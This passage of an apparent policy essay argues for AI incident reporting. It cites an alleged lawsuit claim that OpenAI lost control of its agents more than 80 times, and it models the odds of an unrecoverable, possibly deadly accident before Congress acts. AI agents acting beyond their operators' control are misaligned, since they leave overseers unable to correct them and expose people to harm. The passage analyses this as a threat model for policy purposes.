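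The warnings clearly changed what legislators were willing to propose, but after five months, a short time for a legislature, they had not yet changed what federal law requires of developers. The next accident could happen before the new Congress acts.

The number of warnings is also larger than it first seems. If California's allegation is correct, OpenAI alone had more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. If these are independent draws in the warning model, 80 recoverable accidents in a row would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a ratio of recoverable to unrecoverable accidents worse than about 26 to 1. At 26 to 1, a society that acts after five warnings still has a 17 per cent risk of an unrecoverable accident before it acts. The evidence is biased, because nobody would be counting after an accident that killed everyone, and it comes from models weaker than those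 developers will build next.

Outsiders learned of that figure only through a lawsuit, and it remains unproven. In aviation, by contrast, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA since 1976, so the industry can learn from them. At the Senate hearing, Painter asked for more public information about unwanted behaviour by AI agents, and several senators supported him. California's reporting law covers a loss of control only when somebody dies or is injured, which leaves out most of the incidents that could serve as warnings.
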